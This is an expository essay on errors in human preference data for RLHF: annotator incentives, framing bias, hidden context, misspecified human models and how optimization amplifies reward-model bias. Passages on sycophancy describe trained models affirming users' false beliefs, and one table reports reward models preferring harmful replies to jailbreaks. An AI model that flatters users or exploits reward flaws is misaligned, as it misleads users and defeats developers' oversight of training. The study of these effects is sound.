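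Whether people judge results or decisions matters more when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a safe action worth nothing, or a gamble with an even chance of winning *w* points or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking on average only if *w* is more than 10. People who judge results rank a win above the safe action and the safe action above a loss, whether *w* is 9 or 11. If they do this without error, no number of their answers will reveal whether the agent should gamble. Occasional errors can help, because people are less likely to misrank outcomes that are far apart in value, so the error rate helps reveal the size of the win. People who judge decisions rank the safe action above both outcomes of the gamble when *w* is 9, and below both when it is 11, so their answers show whether the agent should gamble.

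*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge decisions but the software treats their answers as reports of reward. This mismatch makes little difference to most language model training, because developers usually treat a whole reply as a single step. It matters more when annotators judge an agent that has taken a long series of actions.

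### Teaching people to answer as the software expects

If people don't judge the way the software assumes, a developer can change the software or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of changing how people judge, using the same kind of game. They wanted some groups to judge by points collected and others by regret.

The first experiment had three groups of about 40 people. Two groups saw the relevant total beside each clip, without being told to use it, and the third saw no totals. Both displays moved answers towards the intended criterion. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the totals requires knowing the values that the software is supposed to learn.

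In the second experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught participants to calculate one of the totals and gave them practice with feedback. This training also worked in the original game. In a new game with a spaceship, participants who had learned to add up points still did so, but the lesson about regret had no detectable effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, since participants in the regret group reported more difficulty concentrating. In the third experiment, the researchers changed only the wording of the question, which had a significant effect for some criteria and settings but not others.

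Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people use their values to answer, not the values themselves. This is a fair description of their experiments, because the researchers supplied the values and could check what the software learned against them. After people learned to judge by regret, software that assumed they judged this way learned goals that produced near-perfect play more often. After people learned to add up points, their answers fitted the software's assumption more closely, but the goals it learned from them led to comparatively poor play.

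When annotators report their own values, it is harder to tell whether teaching them improves the measurement or changes the values. Suppose a developer teaches annotators to judge an agent by how much time it saves. An annotator who dislikes the way it overwrites files without asking may stop counting that against it. Her answers will become more consistent and easier to fit, but the developer will have removed her objection instead of measuring it. Kahneman made the same complaint about training people to value mugs. The developer could check for this by training one system on answers from before the lesson and another on answers from after it, then asking the same people which system they would rather use. If they prefer the second, the lesson probably helped them express what they wanted, as long as the comparison doesn't just repeat the criterion they were taught.

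### Bids that nobody carried out

Annotators usually earn the same whichever reply they choose. One way to give them a financial stake might be to make them pay for the reply they want, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) procedure. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, used it to ask 117 people what AI-generated text was worth to them. Participants rated replies from four unnamed language models to three requests, picked a model, and bid up to $15 from a bonus allocation against a random price between $0 and $15.

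No purchase took place, so Karim accepts that the bids are hypothetical or only weakly incentivized. Participants still had a reason to bid truthfully if they believed their bids would count, but the experiment can't show that they believed this. They may also have been unsure what they were buying. The paper describes the item in one place as premium access to the chosen model and in another as use of the chosen text, which participants had already read.

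People did not bid significantly more for text they found more beautiful. They bid an estimated 52 cents more for each additional point on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error from about minus 76 cents to plus $1.79. The average bid was $6.70, and about 13% of participants bid nothing. The rest bid about $7.68 on average, close to the $7.50 expected if people picked numbers at random from the allowed range. They may really have valued the models at about that price, but earlier BDM experiments give reason to suspect that the range influenced their bids. Karim concludes that users expect good style and won't pay extra for it, but these bids are too weak a measure to support that conclusion.

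### Paying annotators to be careful

Even if developers can't sell annotators the replies they choose, they can still pay them for being careful. But care is hard to recognize because two careful people may disagree. Developers sometimes include test items with known answers, but only clear-cut pairs have an answer everyone should give, and an annotator who is attentive on those may still guess on the rest.

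*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two other ways a company can check annotators, which are to compare their answers with an expert's or to ask them the same question again. In the paper's model, an annotator either reads a pair carefully and answers like a randomly chosen member of the population, or chooses at random.

Checking annotators against an expert can work badly when tastes differ. Suppose 70% of people prefer reply A. A careful annotator and an expert who each follow their own taste will agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time. A company would need about 160 checks for that gap to be twice the standard error. If the company instead asked each annotator the same question again, about six checks would be enough, assuming a careful annotator repeats their answer 90% of the time and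 a coin-tosser 50%.

The company could then pay a fixed bonus to every annotator who scores above a pass mark, or pay each annotator in proportion to their score. Liu and colleagues compare both with an ideal contract, under which the company could see exactly how careful each annotator was. As the number of checks *n* grows, the company's loss relative to the ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* with proportional pay, but only in proportion to 1/√(*n* log *n*) with a pass mark. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut the loss by three-quarters under proportional pay and by a little more than half under the pass mark. They also prove that no other kind of contract shrinks the loss at a faster rate than proportional pay.

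These results depend on the assumption that a careless annotator answers at random. An annotator who wants the bonus without the work could always choose the longer reply. She would choose the same reply each time she saw a pair, even if the company swapped the replies' positions, and would score better than a careful colleague who sometimes changes her mind. The bonus would then encourage the systematic error that does the most damage in training. A company could guard against this by including pairs in which the longer reply is plainly worse, but it would have to anticipate each shortcut.

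Ordinary users are harder to check, because a chatbot can't keep asking them the same question. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose to show users replies from two models, one of which is known to be better. Suppose attentive users prefer the better model 70% of the time. Someone who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time. Cai and Li describe each user by an attentiveness level *η* between 0 and 1 and assume that

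P(chooses the better model) = 1/2 + *η* × (*μ* − 1/2)

where *μ* is the share an attentive user would choose, here 0.7. A user who picks the better model 60% of the time has an estimated attentiveness of one half. The developer keeps the answers of attentive users and drops the rest. Nobody receives any money, so the method selects careful answers without giving anyone a reason to be more careful.

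The developer needs a separate estimate of *μ*, because a user who picks the better model 60% of the time could be fully attentive if *μ* is 0.6 or mostly guessing if *μ* is 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples to estimate it. The simplest version of their method also assumes that *μ* is the same for everyone. Someone who asks mainly for poems may sincerely prefer the model that is worse overall, and the filter would treat her as inattentive. The paper proposes grouping users or accounting for what they ask, which would help with differences in subject but not in taste among people who ask for the same things.

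### Exaggerating to move an average

A careful annotator may still answer untruthfully if she cares about the resulting system. Suppose three people decide how formal an AI assistant should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average of their answers. Ann wants 4, Ben wants 5 and Carla wants 6. If they all answer truthfully, the developer sets the assistant to 5. If Carla says 9 instead, the average becomes 6, which is what she wants.

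Ann can exaggerate in the other direction. Once each of them has exaggerated as far as the scale allows, Ann says 0, Ben says 5 and Carla says 10. The average is 5 again, so nobody has gained, but the developer's data now shows strong disagreement among three people who nearly agree. With comparisons instead of a scale, Carla could exaggerate by always choosing the more formal reply, even when she only slightly prefers it.

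If the developer used the median (the middle answer), Carla would gain nothing by saying 9, because the median would still be Ben's 5. Saying anything below 5 could only move the result away from what she wants. Truthful answers would then be best for all three.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that people can exploit the fact that language models have many features to set. In one of its examples, retold here with concrete features, one annotator cares only about accuracy and another only about friendliness. The developer wants the style with the higher total benefit.

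| Style | Accuracy | Friendliness | Total if both are truthful | Total if the first annotator pretends to dislike friendliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Blunt | 3/4 | 0 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

When both annotators are truthful, the developer picks the balanced style. If the first annotator claims to dislike friendliness as much as she likes accuracy, the developer picks the blunt style. Her benefit rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the other annotator's falls from 1/2 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, one annotator who misreports her preferences can destroy almost all of the benefit the group could have had.

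A training method that removes every incentive to answer untruthfully can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/*k* of the best possible average benefit for *k* annotators. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person's wishes or choose between two fixed options. Following one person works badly when everyone else wants the opposite, as does choosing between two options that nobody likes.

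They avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the system independently, so that increasing accuracy never reduces friendliness. Their method estimates how much each annotator cares about each feature and takes the median for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it optimizes for the worst plausible values of those medians. Answering truthfully is then approximately the best strategy for annotators. They prove a limit on how much anyone could gain by lying, which halves when the number of comparisons per annotator quadruples. The method also assumes that the developer knows the relevant features, that each person's benefit is a weighted sum of them, and that answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

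The median has its own drawback, which is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If two people mildly like jokes in replies (+1 each) and a third hates them (−10), the median is +1, which favors including jokes even though the group loses 8 points overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this kind of loss shrinks as the number of annotators grows. But a larger group also adds to the estimation error. A developer who doubles the number of annotators needs four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep the paper's upper bound on that error constant.

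When the right answer to a question becomes known later, a developer can reward accuracy instead. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider drivers who report traffic to a navigation service. A driver who thinks there is a 70% chance of congestion, and expects another driver to say 50%, could report 90% to bring the average to 70%. In their scheme, the service later checks the reports against road sensors and gives more weight to drivers who have been accurate. They prove that truthful reporting is then best and that the service comes to rely on the most accurate drivers. The scheme can't be used to judge which of two condolence letters is kinder, because no later measurement will settle that.

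Exaggeration probably matters less in a larger group. If Carla were one of 1,000 people, saying 9 instead of 6 would move the average by 0.003. A paid annotator also may not care how the finished system behaves. Carla would have more reason to exaggerate on a small panel or as part of an organized group.

### Whether honesty looks best

Like the proof behind the BDM procedure, all of these theorems assume that people know which answers serve them best. Hao and Duan report good results from fine-tuning language models on real datasets, but those results measure how well the software learns and don't show whether a driver would realize that answering honestly is in their interest.

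Even the median rule for three people fails the stricter standard that Shengwu Li proposed for auctions. If Carla truthfully says 6, the worst outcome is that Ann and Ben both say 0 and the assistant is set to 0. If she says 9, the best outcome is that someone else says 6 and she gets exactly what she wants. As with a sealed bid, anyone who compares those two cases will think exaggeration is worth trying. With many features and a safety margin for uncertainty, an annotator could hardly work out for herself that exaggerating doesn't help, so she would have to trust the developer's assurance that it doesn't.

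Researchers could test whether people understand how their feedback is combined by assigning them preferences. They could tell each of three participants which setting she should want and pay her $10, minus $1 for every point between that setting and the group's result. The result would be the average of the three answers in some groups and the median in others. Participants who understand the payments should exaggerate more under the average than under the median. If they exaggerate equally under both, the median has not made them honest, even though truthful reporting is theoretically their best strategy under it. If they are equally truthful under both, they may dislike lying, and the result would not show whether they understood the incentive.

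## What do these errors do to a trained system, and what reduces them?

The training software receives only an annotator's verdict, with no record of anything she misunderstood. The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much more harm her errors do when they are biased in one direction than when they are random.

Suppose reply A deserves a score 0.5 higher than reply B. The figures below are illustrative calculations from the formula, not experimental results.

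| Annotators' answers | Share choosing A | Lead the software gives A |
|---|---|---|
| They fit the formula exactly | 62% | 0.50 |
| Chance reverses 10% of them | 60% | 0.40 |
| The wording shifts every comparison by 0.8 towards B | 43% | −0.30 |

Random reversals shrink A's lead without eliminating it, but the framing effect puts B ahead. With 100 comparisons, A has about a 5% chance of winning a majority by luck despite the framing. With 1,000, the chance is about one in a million, so collecting more data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. A loses its majority once the framing affects about 62% of the answers. Random reversals would have to affect more than half of the answers to reverse the ranking.

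Random error still distorts the learned scores somewhat. If reply A should score 5 points above reply B, randomly reversing 10% of the comparisons cuts the gap to about 2.1. A dangerously bad reply then looks only moderately bad, which matters if a system has to weigh a small risk of giving such a reply against a modest benefit.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, ask what happens if distress or strain changes which replies an annotator rewards. If these effects scatter evenly around a stable preference, they average out. But if annotators are often under strain and it pushes their answers in the same direction, averaging does not remove the effect, even if the causes of their strain differ. Shared working conditions can also make answers correlated, so each adds less information. By a standard statistical formula, 1,000 answers with a correlation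 of 0.05 between any two estimate an average about as precisely as 20 independent answers.

Checking annotators against each other doesn't remove a shared error, because people who make the same mistake agree, and an annotator who avoids it looks careless. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis and propose an audit to test it. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content, and less comes from people who compare replies.

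### When the data leave out the context

A standard reward model takes only the request and the reply as input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything else that influenced the verdict, such as who the annotator is, which criterion she applied or whom she thought the reply was for.

They proved in 2023 that standard training then combines people's answers like a *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. A reply's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies. The learned scores rank replies in the same order as their Borda counts if the data is unlimited and every pair of replies is compared equally often.

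Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the minority who need the money. A Borda count can also go against the majority, as in this invented case where 60% of users need financial aid.

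| Reply | Value to users who need aid (60%) | Value to the others (40%) | Average value | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a detailed guide to grants | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B: a general overview of costs | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 70% |
| C: a link to a college website | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 20% |

Reply A has the highest average value, and 60% of users prefer it to either alternative. But B gets the highest score, because everybody prefers it to C. The fitted scores put B about 0.3 ahead of A, which would imply that only 42% of users prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking of two replies can therefore depend on which other replies the developer included.

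Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone. Comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer something, so a student who badly needs the grant and one who is mildly curious about it give the same answer. This problem differs from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences, because here nobody has made a mistake. Ignoring strength can even be an advantage, since it stops a few people with extreme views from dominating. If hidden context scatters people's values in the same way for every reply, the learned order generally matches the average values.

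*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the loss as *distortion*, which is the best average value a system could achieve if its developer knew what users valued, divided by the average value the trained system achieves. A chatbot that always gave reply B would have a distortion of 6/4, or 1.5. The paper assumes that people choose probabilistically, which allows much less pessimistic limits on distortion than classic voting theory, where people always pick what they prefer. This is probably because people who are nearly indifferent often pick either reply, while people with a strong preference rarely pick the worse one, so the frequency of a choice partly reflects the strength of the preference.

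### A slightly wrong model of people

The Bradley–Terry model only approximates how people choose. Researchers who study inverse reinforcement learning have disagreed about whether a good approximation is enough.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that a slightly wrong model of how a person behaves can lead an observer to badly wrong conclusions about that person's goals. When actions vary continuously, as in steering, they can construct such a case for any set of observed actions. The hypothetical person in their construction is oddly attracted to precisely the actions that ended up in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

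They also proved that, under a condition called *log-concavity*, the expected error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the gap between the assumed and the actual behaviour. Roughly, the condition means that making chocolate better never leads someone who prefers chocolate to switch to vanilla. Some simple navigation problems violate it, but it held for many of the biases they simulated, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence about controlling random events.

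Hong and colleagues collected data from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. An observer who assumed near-perfect play made large errors about where they were trying to land, and these errors shrank as the observer's model of the players moved closer to their real behaviour. The result is encouraging, but the researchers moved the model directly towards a program that imitated the players. A developer who doesn't know how people really behave may improve one part of a model and make another worse.

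The dispute is partly about what counts as a small error. Suppose a walker can take a route that pays $900 now, or one that pays $1,000 a step later and has a view she values at $5. She discounts each step of delay by 10%, so the later payment is worth $900 to her, and she favours the route with the view by $5. An observer who assumes she discounts by 9% thinks the later payment is worth $910 to her. This $10 error is small compared with the payments, but to explain why she favours that route by only $5, he has to conclude that she dislikes the view.

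Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, criticize Hong and colleagues for measuring the numerical distance between rewards, because two sets of rewards can be numerically very close and still rank every course of action in opposite orders. They instead measure how much the true and inferred rewards disagree about which courses of action are better. On this measure, an arbitrarily small error about a person's discounting, or about how she thinks actions lead to consequences, can make the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. The second error is close to overlooking a game-form misconception. These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate suggest that prior knowledge about what people could want might rule some of them out.

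In the simulations from *Human irrationality*, when people had a systematic bias, assuming they were rational apart from random noise greatly harmed inference. Assuming the right kind of bias often helped a great deal, even when its estimated strength was wrong. An observer who knows that people are short-sighted may therefore not need to know exactly how short-sighted they are.

These results don't transfer directly to chatbots, because developers usually treat a whole reply as one step, so there is no delay to discount. In the model that Skalse and Abate study, a wrong estimate of how noisily people choose doesn't harm the ranking. This is also true of the Bradley–Terry formula, where such a mistake multiplies every score by the same factor and leaves the replies in the same order. But when two replies are nearly tied, a small systematic error is enough to reverse them. If 51% of people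 prefer A, a bias that switches two answers in a hundred from A to B puts B ahead.

### What optimization adds

A slight bias in a reward model can become a strong bias in the language model trained on it. In the idealized version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(*β* × score), where *β* measures how hard the developer optimizes, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a language model initially writes replies like A 80% of the time and replies like B 20%. The next table applies this rule to the leads calculated earlier, where A is the better reply.

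| *β* | Share of B replies with accurate scores | With random reversals | With the framing shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 13% | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 2% | 3% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 83% |

Random errors slow the improvement a little. The framing shift makes the system worse, and more optimization increases the harm. Only 57% of annotators chose B, but the trained system writes replies like B 83% of the time.

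Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several replies, and keep the one with the highest score. If every B reply scores even slightly higher than every A reply, B wins whenever at least one of the candidates is a B. With 16 candidates, this happens 97% of the time.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this mechanism for sycophancy, the tendency to affirm a user's belief even when it is false. The paper cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues suggesting that people prefer replies that agree with the user. It proves that optimization increases sycophancy when agreeing replies are overrepresented among those with high scores. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief largely avoids this effect, because optimization has hardly any agreeing replies to amplify.

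Stronger optimization can reduce sycophancy at first and then increase it. Suppose replies that correct the user all score 1, while 99% of replies that agree score 0 and the remaining 1% score 3. If 20% of replies agree before training, the share falls to about 10% at *β* = 1 but rises to about 50% at *β* = 3, because strong optimization favours the few agreeing replies that score 3. A developer who stopped after mild training would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

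Shapira and colleagues tested several models and datasets and found that rewards often favoured agreement, which caused behaviour to drift in every configuration they considered. In some tests the researchers introduced the biases themselves, so the results are better evidence of how bias grows than of how much bias comes from ordinary annotators.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies, and they derive the smallest correction that keeps sycophancy from rising above its level before training. This addresses the amplification directly, but the developer has to know which bias to look for and be able to recognize replies that show it. It also does not reduce sycophancy the model already had before training.

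### Cleaning the answers

Showing annotators the same item twice reveals random error but not a stable bias, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. Rewording the item can reveal a framing effect, but the developer still won't know which wording to trust. The evidence for both methods is about annotators' answers, not the systems trained on them. One example is the claim that dropping inconsistent annotators reverses 18.6% of harm verdicts.

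Testing annotators on items with known answers tends to catch random errors, which are less harmful than systematic ones. Suppose A is plainly better and leads by 4 points, so that 98% of careful annotators choose it. Randomly reversing 10% of choices lowers that share to 89%, which a developer can easily notice. The framing shift that reversed the closer comparison lowers it only to 96%. An annotator could therefore pass nearly all of these tests and still get close comparisons systematically wrong.

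Randomizing the order or wording can turn a systematic error into a random one. If half of the comparisons carry a shift of 0.8 towards B and half carry an equal shift towards A, 61% of people choose A and its fitted lead is 0.43, close to the true 0.5. Position on the screen is easy to randomize, and Keswani and colleagues did so by swapping patients between left and right. With wording, the developer can't be sure that two versions shift choices equally in opposite directions. Randomizing order or wording also doesn't remove the effect of length, because length is part of the reply itself. The developer would have to produce versions of the same reply at different lengths.

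### Better reward models

If unrecorded context causes the errors, a developer could record it. In the college example, a chatbot with information about who needed aid could give reply A to those users and reply B to the others. The average value would be 7.6, higher than if every user got the same reply. But users may not want to disclose their finances, and developers may not know in advance which facts matter.

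Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to detect hidden context without recording it. Their reward model predicts a range of scores for each reply, and a wide range suggests the verdict depends on something the data leave out. They used public data from Anthropic in which annotators had judged some replies by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They then tested the reward models on *jailbreaks*, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

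| Training data and scoring method | Prefers the harmful reply to a jailbreak | Agrees with people about which reply is more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness verdicts only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness verdicts only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, with ordinary scores | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a range of scores | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, using the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each reply by the low end of its range nearly halved the preference for harmful replies, while agreement about helpfulness fell by 2 points. This method penalizes replies that are good by one standard and bad by another. The range didn't help without this penalty. These results are for reward models, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with them.

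Recording the context of a judgment isn't enough if each context always comes with the same kind of request. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats this as *confounding*, in which a hidden cause affects both what people see and how they judge it. For instance, medical experts ask technical questions, receive technical answers and like them. A reward model trained on their judgments may learn to favor jargon in general.

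They tested this on the Anthropic data, extended with artificial verdicts so that every reply is judged by both standards. Each reward model received information about which standard a verdict followed. The difficult test was to predict verdicts for the other kind of request, such as how someone concerned with helpfulness would judge replies to a harmful request. They compared an *adversarial* model, which learns to ignore features of the text that reveal the annotator's objective, with a simpler one.

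| Training requests that match the annotator's objective | Accuracy of the simple model on mismatched requests | Accuracy of the adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no confounding) | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

The adversarial model helped most when the confounding was strong but incomplete. When the confounding was complete, both models did little better than chance, because the data contained no examples that could separate the objective from the kind of request. Better software cannot supply those examples, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend assigning requests to annotators at random instead of letting people judge replies to their own requests.

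The same difficulty arises when two qualities of a reply usually occur together. In another of their experiments, the rewards depended on truthfulness and following instructions. On test cases that mostly set one quality against the other, accuracy was 64.5% when the two were uncorrelated in training and 59.7% when their correlation was 0.6, about the same as in the dataset they used. To prevent this, a developer could create pairs of replies that differ in only one quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also suggest asking people for their reasons, although in PRISM the qualities people had called important were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave.

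Another approach is to model how people reach a decision. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, assume that a person first simplifies each fact and then combines the results. For example, someone choosing who should receive a kidney may care only whether a patient has dependents, not how many. Their model learns each person's simplifications from that person's choices. It predicted kidney decisions at least as well as earlier models, and people can inspect the rules it learned.

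Accurate prediction doesn't show that the rules reflect what people want. A person who ignores the number of dependents may think it is irrelevant or may be saving effort, and the model would reproduce her choice either way. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, the program that best predicted behaviour was the worst at inferring goals. Cousins and colleagues also assume that the order of the two options makes no difference, so a developer would still need to randomize the order.

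### Evidence from trained systems

A cleaner dataset or a more accurate reward model is useful only if the system trained with it behaves better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues came closer to showing such an improvement by teaching people to judge by regret, but only in a simple game whose values the researchers had supplied.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar cite evidence that training several reward models and combining their scores makes the resulting language model more robust, though it doesn't fully stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward. Combining scores helps when the reward models make different mistakes. But if 57% of annotators chose the worse reply because of its wording, reward models trained on those choices will probably all make the same mistake.

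Corrections for annotator bias are hard to test because the people who judge the finished chatbots may share that bias. If annotators favoured long replies, judges comparing a system trained with the correction to one trained without it may do so too, and would then prefer the uncorrected system. For sycophancy, a developer can avoid this by giving both systems questions that contain a false belief and counting how often each endorses it. Differences in tone or tact can't be counted this way, so the judges would at least need to see replies of equal length in random order.

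## If asking helps to form a preference, what should a system learn?

Suppose Nora has cancer and must choose between surgery and radiation. Her doctor tells her that of every 100 patients who have surgery, 90 survive the operation and 50 are alive after five years. Of every 100 who have radiation, all survive the treatment and 40 are alive after five years. She chooses surgery. A week later, another doctor gives her the same figures as deaths. Of every 100 patients who have surgery, 10 die during the operation and 50 are dead within five years. Of every 100 who have radiation, none die during treatment and 60 are dead within five years. Now she chooses radiation. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites classic experiments with this kind of result, in which people favoured a treatment more when they heard how many patients survive than when they heard how many die.

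Nora's hospital wants an AI system to learn from her answers so that it can later advise her, or her doctors if she is unconscious. If she had a settled ranking of the treatments, the system would only have to find it. If she forms her preference while answering, both her answers may be honest, and the designer has to decide what the system should learn.

| What the system tries to learn | What this involves in Nora's case |
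|---|---|
| Her choice as she made it | Recording "surgery" or "radiation", depending on which doctor asked |
| Her choice without mistakes about the procedure | Checking what she thinks each answer will lead to, correcting her if she is wrong, and asking again |
| The choice she would make if informed | Finding out what she would choose if she knew what recovery from each treatment is like |
| Her welfare or considered values | Judging which treatment is better for her, or fits best with what she cares about on reflection |

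Further down the table, the system relies less on what Nora said and more on somebody's judgment about her.

### The case for correcting choices

A system that follows a mistaken choice can give a person something she doesn't want. Suppose the hospital's form asks Nora which treatment she prefers, and she believes that ticking "surgery" books an operation for the next morning, when it only books a talk with a surgeon. She ticks "radiation" to give herself more time, and the system records a preference she doesn't have.

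Many economists would correct far more than this. They treat choices that break the rules of rational choice as mistakes, work out what the person would have chosen without those mistakes, and use the result as a guide to what is good for her. Critics and supporters call this *preference purification*. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, want to steer people away from decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This approach is appealing because it seems to respect the person's own judgment. Someone who corrects a mistake can claim to be helping the person get what she wants, unlike a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate.

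*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a medical version proposed by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker. A doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about risky treatments, and the answers conflict. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers to estimate how the patient distorts probabilities and how much more losses weigh than gains. She then replaces both estimates with the values that standard theory requires and picks the treatment that comes out best. If the answers suggest that the patient weighs a 10% risk of death as though it were 20%, the corrected model weighs it as 10%.

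### An inner agent with an answer to everything

Infante and colleagues object that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. The economist tries to look past the shell to the agent's preferences. But no psychological theory explains how such an agent would reason, or why its reasoning would produce a complete ranking of the options.

Their example of the problem is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner is Joe with Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows everything about how cake and fruit would affect his health and enjoyment. If those facts don't settle which is better overall, he can take whichever catches his eye without making an error in reasoning. So even if Joe's reasoning had no limits, his choice might still depend on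 the display.

A perfect reasoner in Nora's position would see that 90 survivors and 10 deaths describe the same operation, and that surgery can't be both better and worse than radiation. But she might still not know which view to give up, because reasoning alone may not settle whether a better chance of living five years is worth a one-in-ten risk of dying next week. Similarly, it is hard to justify owners valuing a coffee mug so much more than other people do, but the gap doesn't show whether the owners' price is too high or the others' too low.

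Infante and colleagues also doubt that the doctor's model corrects a mistake. Someone who has been told that a risk is 1% will say 1% when asked what it is, and Nora likewise knows that her risk is 10%. She gives that risk more weight than standard theory allows, which is an error only if she was trying to follow the theory.

People can sometimes resolve such conflicts by thinking about them. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, found that his own choices broke his axioms. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. He then rewrote both problems as draws from 100 numbered tickets and saw that 89 of the tickets in each problem paid the same whichever option he took. With the other 11 tickets, both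 problems offered the same choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He preferred the certain money, so he reversed his second choice. Infante and colleagues don't object to resolving the conflict this way, but they doubt that it was the only correct way, or that it shows what people who haven't gone through the exercise already prefer.

### What survives the objection

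Purification may not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that we can make sense of it through *structural* rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of *procedural* rationality, which concerns how she reasons. An economist can then call Nora's choices incoherent without imagining a hidden Nora who reasons perfectly. This answers the psychological complaint, but it doesn't settle what the hospital should do, because choosing surgery under both descriptions would be as coherent as choosing radiation under both.

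Hausman, who supports purification, commented on the objection, and Infante and colleagues replied to him in *'On the Econ within'* (2016). On Hausman's account of preference, sound reasoning rules out a ranking that changes with irrelevant wording, but he doesn't claim that it always produces a ranking. He therefore has to allow, as they do, that Nora may have no preference to recover.

Bleichrodt and his colleagues make a more modest case for their correction. They admit that it is controversial whether true underlying preferences exist, and offer the correction as the best they can think of when someone has to decide. Infante and colleagues don't object to a doctor who reconciles a patient's conflicting answers in order to use them, as long as she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. They call this *regularisation*. The term also suits a reward model that gives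 each reply a single score after training on conflicting verdicts. The score may be useful even if nobody had such a number in mind.

The objection is weak for mistakes about facts. Infante and colleagues themselves give the example of households that buy energy from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are complicated. To call this a mistake, we need only assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. The same is true of students who ask $4 for a $2 card because they misread the rules. Nora's belief about the form is also false whatever she wants, and correcting it doesn't require her to have complete or consistent preferences. Game-form misconceptions are therefore the safest kind of error to remove.

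But removing them may not leave a stable preference. Once Nora understands the form, she may still tick "surgery" after hearing about survivors and "radiation" after hearing about deaths. It is also safer to correct her answer by asking her again than by having a system calculate what she would have ticked. The system would need a theory of how she answers, and if her answer depends on the wording, there may be no single answer to calculate.

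### Honest answers from uninformed people

Nora can understand the form perfectly and still know little about life after either treatment. To find out, she would have to read a good deal and talk to former patients. *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (Camara, Immorlica and Lucier, 2025) studies what happens when learning about an option takes time and effort. The BDM procedure rewards people for stating what they currently expect an item to be worth to them, but it gives them little reason to find out more, so their answers can be truthful but uninformed.

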